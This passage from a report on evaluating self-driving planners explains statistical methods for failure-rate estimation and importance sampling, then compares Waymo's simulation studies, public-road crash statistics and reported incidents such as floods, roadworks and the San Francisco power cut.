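The standard error above assumes that every pair gives independent information. *Fail2Drive*'s pairs belong to 17 classes with about six pairs each, and a planner that drives into one fully blocked road will probably drive into the next. If the changes within a class of m pairs have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

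1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With six pairs per class and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2. The 100 pairs then give as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to 10–38 points. The wider interval is right for a claim about new kinds of change, but unnecessary if the tester only wants to know how the planner does on these 17 classes.

Zeng and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap to account for similarity among scenarios. They grouped scenarios by recorded scene or map, resampled whole groups 10,000 times, and calculated the interval from the spread of the results. The 5-point rise in Diffusion Planner's failure rate on nuScenes has an interval of 2 to 10 points. The intervals are much wider for the 50-point rise on the four turning scenarios (0 to 100) and the 20-point rise on the 11 crossing scenarios (−2 to 57). These breakdowns can help choose what to test next, but they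 are too imprecise to rank the planner's weaknesses.

Breaking results down by class also produces false alarms. If a planner were equally good on both versions of every route, and a tester checked 17 classes separately at the usual 5% level, at least one class would show a "significant" change about 58% of the time.

Repeating a scenario with different random seeds improves the precision of an estimated failure rate less than running the same number of new scenarios. Suppose a planner passes 55% of routes, and four fifths of the variation in its results comes from differences between routes. One run on each of 100 routes gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Three runs on each route reduce it only to 4.6, whereas one run on each of 300 routes would reduce it to 2.9. Zeng and colleagues therefore averaged the four runs of each scenario and treated the average as one result.

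Repeating a test can show whether a particular failure happens every time or only occasionally, but not how much the result would change if someone retrained the planner. That variation matters when researchers claim that one training method is better than another.

### When a planner never fails

A planner with no failures in a test still has an unknown failure rate. If it fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

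p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a planner completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A planner with a true failure rate of 1% would still have a 5% chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The runs also have to be a fair sample of the situations the claim covers. Ten scenes with 30 seeds each make 300 runs, but if the planner either always passes or always fails each scene, the test has only ten independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26% of scenes.

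In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving on a track at the University of Michigan. A dummy car turned left across its path in five cases, and a dummy child crossed the road in five others. The Tesla avoided a collision every time. Even if each set of five were a random sample, the upper bound on the collision rate in each situation would be about 45%. The researchers ran the ten cases to show that their method works on a real car and did not present them as a full safety test.

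To get more information from each case, the companion paper, *Part I* (2026), assumes that a system that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The range of cases counted as similar is smaller when the case is riskier. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, avoided a collision in all 36 of its cut-in cases, which under this assumption was enough to certify it for cut-ins at a 95% confidence level. Without the assumption, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 8%.

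The assumption can be wrong, because software sometimes fails in a very narrow range of conditions. In another test, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware.Universe got stuck in a roundabout only when another vehicle was in a particular position relative to it. Passing tests of similar positions would not have ruled out that bug.

### From test results to risk on the road

To estimate how often a planner would fail on the road, a tester needs the frequency f of each type of scenario and the planner's failure rate p in it:

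failures per km = Σ fₖ × pₖ

If a car encounters an event once per 100,000 km and the planner fails 40% of the time, the event causes one failure per 250,000 km. If the event actually happens once per 10,000 km, it causes one failure per 25,000 km. The event's frequency is often less certain than the planner's failure rate. With 40 failures in 100 independent runs, uncertainty from the test alone gives a range of only about 200,000 to 330,000 km per failure at the first frequency.

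Frequencies can even reverse a ranking. In this invented example, hard cut-ins happen once per 1,000 km and blocked roads once per 100,000 km.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, hard cut-ins | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate, blocked roads | 60% | 10% |
| Plain average | 30.5% | 6% |
| Failures per 100,000 km | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Planner A would fail less often on the road, even though planner B looks five times better on the plain average. A full comparison would also account for how serious each failure is, since driving into a blocked road may be worse than a minor collision during a cut-in.

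The average failure rate on a set of hard scenes doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road, because it depends on how many scenes of each type the tester included. Autoware.Universe collided in about 22% of the runs across the 14 situations that Liu and colleagues tested. Its collision rate was 0% in six situations, 56% when another car turned left across its path, and 79% when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The left-turn test had 99 cases and the pedestrian test had 33. Swapping those counts would have raised the average even with the same system. The mix of scenes within each type also affects the average, as the severity settings for generated attacks showed.

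Crash statistics count situations that human drivers handled badly, so they don't show how often each situation occurs. People may meet one type of situation thousands of times for every crash. If a learned planner is bad at something that people find easy, weighting by human crashes would understate the problem. Crash statistics can help testers decide which situations to cover first. Zeng and colleagues use them to measure coverage, and the 11 crash types that their method could generate account for 46.9% of US crashes.

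### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to simulate dangerous events often and still estimate how often they would cause crashes in ordinary traffic. The simulator makes the events more common than they really are, then gives each crash a smaller weight to correct for this:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of that run in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator.

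Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the planner crashes in 20% of those. A tester makes the cut-in happen in half of 1,000 simulated encounters and sees 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one crash per 50,000 encounters. Seeing 100 crashes without importance sampling would take about 5 million encounters.

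In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied this to whole driving systems, including one that used camera images. They trained models to imitate drivers recorded on a Californian motorway, then simulated five vehicles driven by these models around the car under test. After each batch of runs, their algorithm selected the most dangerous ones and made similar starting positions, speeds and driving styles more likely in the next batch. In later batches, other vehicles tended to box the car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

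Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. For the rarest events, 100,000 runs of either method gave an estimate of 2.0 per 100,000, but importance sampling reduced the standard error from 1.4 to 0.9.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced the testing needed by much more. They trained simulated vehicles to decide when to make a dangerous move, using only moments when a crash was possible as training data. In 400 m motorway drives, the car under test crashed in 0.32% of runs among these vehicles, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic (0.000016%). After weighting, the crash rates estimated from the two kinds of traffic agreed. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs on average with the trained vehicles, instead of 190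 million.

Liu and colleagues used a similar approach to test Autoware.Universe on simulated city streets. Their simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often this happens until the simulated crashes matched real ones. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe had a weighted crash rate of one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The system received the true positions of other vehicles, so this figure excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

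The researchers tuned the traffic model to crash statistics, so its close match with Michigan's records is not independent evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic. Matching human crashes also doesn't guarantee that the situations in which Autoware.Universe fails are as common in the simulator as on real roads. Several of its crashes happened when an aggressive driver entered a roundabout in front of it. But even if such situations were ten times too common in the simulator, Autoware.Universe would still crash about 100 times as often as people do.

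Importance sampling can also give estimates that are too low. It is correct on average only if the simulator can produce every kind of crash possible in the traffic model. If the simulator produces one kind very rarely, most tests will miss that kind completely, while an occasional test will include one with a huge weight. Feng and colleagues found that one way of training their vehicles underestimated the crash rate. O'Kelly and colleagues' results for the camera-based system may show the same problem. The weighted estimate was lower than the ordinary simulation's at all four danger thresholds, and less than half of it at one (19 against 43 per 100,000). A tester can check for this by running a large ordinary simulation at a threshold that is crossed more often, where both methods should agree.

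Some newer work uses related methods only to find failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two of them to a commercial self-driving truck system and reports failures that ordinary random simulation did not find. Engineers can fix those failures, but they can't estimate a crash rate from the number found without applying the importance weights.

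### Hazards missing from the model

Leaving a type of scenario out of the sum has the same effect as setting its frequency to zero. Importance sampling doesn't fix this, because weights can only correct the frequency of events that the traffic model contains. Feng and colleagues modelled moving vehicles and road layout but not weather, and Liu and colleagues simulated daytime driving in dry weather. Simulations like these can reveal an unexpected reaction to a merging car, such as the roundabout bug, but not how the planner would react to a fallen power line if the model contains no power lines.

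Recorded driving can help bound the failure rate from hazards missing from the list. Suppose a check of 10 million km of typical driving finds no unlisted hazards. By the zero-failure rule, such hazards probably occur less than once per 3.3 million km, so even if the planner failed every time, they would add at most one failure over that distance. That bound might be tight enough for minor collisions, but it is far too loose for a claim about deaths, because the United States has only about one road death per 150 million km driven.

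### How much road driving would be needed

A developer could avoid scenario lists and traffic models by driving on real roads and counting crashes. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the zero-failure rule to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

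Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, because the estimate requires nearly 100 deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 400 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one engineer asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years.

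Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven about 221 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Average American drivers would have about 2.4 deaths over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 9% chance of having none. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate its total would have passed 275 million in about July 2026. But the national average is a rough benchmark, because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

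Less severe crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough for Waymo (2026) to show a statistically significant difference from human drivers in injury crashes and in crashes that set off an airbag. Human drivers would average only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 30% chance of none.

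RAND's argument therefore no longer rules out direct evidence about a large fleet already on the road. It still applies to a new planner before release, which starts with no miles of its own. A fleet's total mileage also combines several software versions, so it is weaker evidence about the latest one.

Comparing two versions of a safe planner on the road takes even longer than comparing one with human drivers. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 221 million miles. If a new version halved that rate, each version would need about 1.7 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing a significant difference. At 4 million miles a week, that is about eight years per version. The two versions would also meet different traffic, so the developer couldn't pair their results scene by scene. In a simulator, both can drive the same scenes within days, but the result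 depends on how realistic the simulator is and how well the tester knows the frequency of each event.

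## Comparing test results with driving on public roads

Tests of a research planner provide little direct evidence about the robotaxis already in service. DrivoR, which drove into 92% of the inserted hazards in *ExceptionDrive*, is a single model that plans from camera images, whereas a robotaxi is a complete driving system. Waymo's cars also use lidar, follow detailed maps and can get help from remote staff, and a developer can add rule-based checks that override a bad plan. Robotaxi companies rarely publish tests of the planner alone, so outsiders mostly see results for the whole system.

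Even open-source software designed for driverless cars is a poor guide to how deployed cars perform. Autoware.Universe crashed in simulation at about 1,000 times the human rate and had only six of the 14 driving skills that Liu and colleagues tested. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police is about a third of the human rate. The comparison therefore has to start from operators' tests, crash records and documented failures of deployed systems.

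### Replacing the drivers in fatal crashes

Waymo has published a counterfactual test of its own system, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The study began with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which was part of the company's service area. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and vehicle data, without knowing who would use the results. The researchers left out crashes that had too little documentation, happened on roads that had changed or were missing from Waymo's map, or happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. In simulation, they replaced only drivers of ordinary passenger vehicles with Waymo's system, which left 72 crashes and 91 drivers.

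They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software from February 2021. An "initiator" made the unexpected move that led to the crash, and a "responder" had to react to it. They timed each simulation so the two road users would collide if neither reacted. Waymo's software received simulated sensor data and could drive normally, while the other road user never braked or swerved. They ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

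| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four that became less severe, another driver turned left across its path, and the benefit varied widely. In one case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

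The perfect initiator score is less impressive than it looks because many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned without a safe gap. A car that follows the rules and stays in its lane will not cause those crashes. Most other human drivers would have avoided them too, since the study selected cases where a particular driver had failed. The set also contains no crashes caused by automated driving software, which may fail in different ways.

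The responder cases are more informative, though the simulations made some of them easier than the real events. Police reports rarely recorded the surrounding traffic, so most simulations left it out, along with any vehicle that might have blocked the view. The simulated roads were dry, and the simulated sensors performed at their average level. The simulations may also have made some crashes harder to avoid, because a real driver might have braked at the last moment. Scanlon and colleagues used Waymo's own simulator and produced one reconstruction per crash, so they could not measure the uncertainty in the 82% avoidance rate.

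### Comparison with an attentive driver

Beating a driver who was in a fatal crash is a low standard, so Waymo also compares its software with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human who is always watching the conflict. No real person drives like this all the time. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes. Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented ten. The software removed 93% of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with the software.

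Sixteen conflicts are too few to settle whether the software or the driver it is compared with is better at avoiding collisions. If the outcomes differed in only two conflicts, both in the software's favour, that could easily be chance, because two differences between equally good drivers would both favour the same driver half the time.

The paper appeared in April 2026 but probably describes much older software. A 2022 Waymo paper cites a study with the same title. The numbers also match those from the 2021 simulations, in which the software avoided 12 responder crashes by braking or steering hard and made another four less severe. The results are therefore weak evidence about the cars now on the road.

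*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a much larger test that the company runs before it starts driverless service in a new area. The test for San Francisco and central Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, and 48% of these involved pedestrians or cyclists. Engineers recorded many of the scenarios on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would have been in danger. They could then change speeds and positions in simulation to make a collision more likely.

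The scenarios fall into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In every group, the software must do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries. Waymo gives NIEON a faster reaction time in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter there. The software met the standard, but the paper gives no pass rates, so readers cannot tell by what margin or where it came close to failing.

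Waymo also checks its simulator against real driving. Before each launch, it repeats about 70 scenarios on a track, with soft dummies that the car can hit safely. The simulator has to predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. Few of the research simulators described earlier have had a similar check, though Waymo's covers only scenarios with soft dummies.

Waymo's scenario library was incomplete despite a systematic search of crash records, road layouts and recorded driving. The company reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over, and 106 (25%) matched nothing in the library. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added new scenarios, but a 25% gap just before launch suggests that other kinds of conflict were still missing.

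The choice of scenarios also limits what a pass can show. Waymo avoids running many tests on conflicts that NIEON would easily handle, because it expects both its software and NIEON to pass them. But these are situations where software might fail and a person would not. Waymo looks for such failures in other ways, including hazard analysis and replaying recorded driving with new software. The collision-avoidance test also starts with a mistake by another road user, so it would not include a flooded road or a dark traffic light on its own.

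A newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), could widen the comparison. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also estimates what other road users might do and chooses between braking, swerving or both. It can slow down before a conflict begins. Waymo (2026) developed ReD with TU Delft and has released research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can examine the standard the company sets for itself. The announcement gives no results for Waymo's cars.

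### Crash rates on public roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
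| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and 97% fewer involving a single vehicle. It had only 48% fewer rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of its injury crashes.

The human rates include two adjustments that favour Waymo, though there are good reasons for both. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones.

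The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, and other researchers can download the mileage and crash data. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways. The human drivers in it include drunk and distracted ones, so a lower crash rate does not show that the cars are safer than an attentive person.

The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It uses operators' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contact for most of that time, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and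 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the reduction was 35% in San Francisco, 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but this result means very little because Waymo drove so few miles there. Collision Repair Mag puts the mileage at about 555,000, and at the average rate human drivers would have only about two reportable crashes over that distance.

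The IIHS result for San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The IIHS and Waymo figures cover different years and kinds of crash. IIHS also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers across the whole urban area without adjusting for the busier streets that Waymo uses, which probably made the human drivers look better.

Both studies depend on reports that operators write. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the descriptions and found that they often leave out important facts. The form listed a police agency for 512 crashes, but for 237 of them the description did not mention the police and the model classified the crash as not reportable. Teoh and colleagues could have missed crashes for the same reason. Even if they had missed as many as they counted, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below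 the human rate.

Part of the fall in injury crashes may come from empty seats rather than better driving, since about half of driverless crashes happen with nobody in the robotaxi. In the crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty robotaxi and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Airbag deployments fell by a similar amount, which suggests that empty seats are not the whole explanation.

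Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, but this explains little of the difference in insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's property damage claims were 88% lower than those for all human drivers and 86% lower than those for drivers of the newest cars. Injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively.

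These results support a large reduction in ordinary crashes for Waymo on the streets it serves. They do not extend to other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the kinds of crash that people and automated cars have. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas human drivers hit and were hit equally often. However, a company could have this pattern and still have a high crash rate.

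### Failures in unusual situations

Crash rates miss many failures. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents, including cars entering roadworks, failing to yield to pedestrians and blocking emergency vehicles. Complaints and online videos are not a random sample, so they cannot give a failure rate, but they can reveal situations that the system handles badly.

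Waymo cars drove into flooded streets in several places, and one passenger had to climb out through a window. In May 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and restricted service in severe weather. The usual benchmarks would probably not have revealed the problem, because water is not a vehicle or pedestrian to avoid and the recorded road layout still shows a clear lane. *ExceptionDrive* includes a family of scenarios with dangerous road surfaces, but they only require the planner to stay out of a marked area in one recorded moment. A flood test should pair a shallow puddle, which the car can cross, with deep water on the same street, where it has to stop.

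The service restriction makes it harder to judge the repair. If cars stay parked during storms, a period without incidents does not show that the software can recognise deep water. Testing the repaired software on a flooded track would provide better evidence.

**Roadworks.** In May 2026, a passenger in San Francisco said that a Waymo car had driven through an active work zone on a freeway, and police responded. Waymo suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places while it reviewed how its cars handle construction. Unlike floods, roadworks are common in published tests. *Fail2Drive*, interPlan and *Dash2Sim* all include them, but mostly at lower speeds than on a freeway.

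The problem occurred despite Waymo's earlier experience with roadworks. Maxwell links to a report of a Waymo car entering a construction site in January 2023. The two incidents illustrate why a developer should test a repair on work zones with different signs, barriers and speeds, as in the experiments that removed the cones or the sign from PlanT 2.0's input. They may have had different causes, so they are not evidence that one particular repair failed. The suspension, like the one for storms, removed the danger without showing that the software had improved. Waymo's published crash comparison excludes freeways, so it does not cover the later incident.

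During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do at junctions. A standard scenario could include a dark traffic light, and a single car might pass the test by asking for help and then driving on. But the test would not show what happens when many cars ask at once. To check a fix for this problem, testers would need to simulate the whole fleet and the remote staff, with a realistic delay before each answer. They should also test whether a car can cross safely without an answer.

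**Emergency scenes.** Austin officials said Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance may cause no collision, so it would look safe by both the crash rate and most planner scores. The right response can be to reverse, mount a kerb or follow a police officer's signal, though each would be wrong in ordinary traffic. A useful test would measure how long the emergency vehicle has to wait.

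Waymo told CNN that it had more than halved the number of emergency calls it makes about passengers, such as those asleep in the car. Those calls also take up responders' time, but reducing them does not show that the cars have become better at getting out of responders' way.

Tesla's robotaxis have failed in ways that look more like the failures in published tests. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* described a video from Austin in which a car moved forward and back several times before driving through plastic posts around an extended kerb. Several planners in *Fail2Drive* also drove into unfamiliar obstacles that were clearly visible. One video cannot show how often this happens, and Tesla's claim of an "impeccable" safety record is also hard to check without detailed mileage and incident data.

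Some incidents would suit a standard test. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Investigators could reconstruct the crash and replace the Waymo car with a model of an attentive driver, as in the Chandler study. The reconstruction should include the approach to the school, because a careful driver might already have slowed down there.

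### What regulators ask for

The main federal tool in the United States is a reporting rule. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within the previous 30 seconds. The rule is mainly meant to find defects that may need a recall. It doesn't set scenarios that a car must pass or require companies to report their mileage. An amendment in June 2025 raised the reporting threshold for minor damage closer to the one for human drivers, which makes new reports easier to compare with human drivers' crashes but harder to compare with older reports.

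IIHS supports Waymo's claim of fewer crashes but says the crash-reporting system cannot keep track of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and read the descriptions by hand. If every company had to report its mileage, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately, researchers could calculate crash rates for each one. Crash reports would still omit incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking a fire engine.

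States have begun to address that gap after the fact. California has adopted rules that let police issue citations to the operators of driverless cars. Arizona legislators proposed requiring companies to report near-misses, but the bill did not advance. Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so they could reveal a recurring fault sooner if companies defined them the same way.

Scenario tests have a clearer place in international guidance. The standard ISO 34502 covers how to choose scenarios and allows comparison with a model of a competent driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* cites it in support of Waymo's method, and also cites 2022 United Nations guidelines on how to show that a simulator is accurate enough. Such guidance can make a company's test more systematic, but a fixed list of scenarios would have the same weakness as Waymo's library.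 Regulators would need to add new cases after incidents and keep some of them secret, so developers could not tune their software to the test.

### How both records can be true

A serious weakness can have almost no effect on an average crash rate. Suppose that robotaxis always mishandle an unusual situation that a person might handle correctly almost every time. If the situation occurred once per million miles and one failure in 100 injured someone, the fleet's injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, still 82% below the human rate. But at 4 million miles a week, the fleet would mishandle the situation about four times a week, injuring someone about twice a year.

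The largest reductions are in crashes that a car can often prevent by staying in its lane, obeying signals and watching the road continuously. Automated systems do these things on every trip without getting tired or drunk. Recognising deep water or making room for an ambulance takes different abilities, which the cars need far less often.

Human drivers' mistakes are also more independent of one another. If one person misjudges a flooded street, other drivers may still turn back, but thousands of robotaxis can share the same fault and fail at the same time, as in the power cut. A per-mile average does not show whether failures happen together.

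The number of incidents can grow even as the software improves. A company that halves its failure rate but drives four times as far will have twice as many failures. Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep meeting new situations there. Each new city can add road layouts, weather and local customs that were missing from the earlier crash record and the scenario library.
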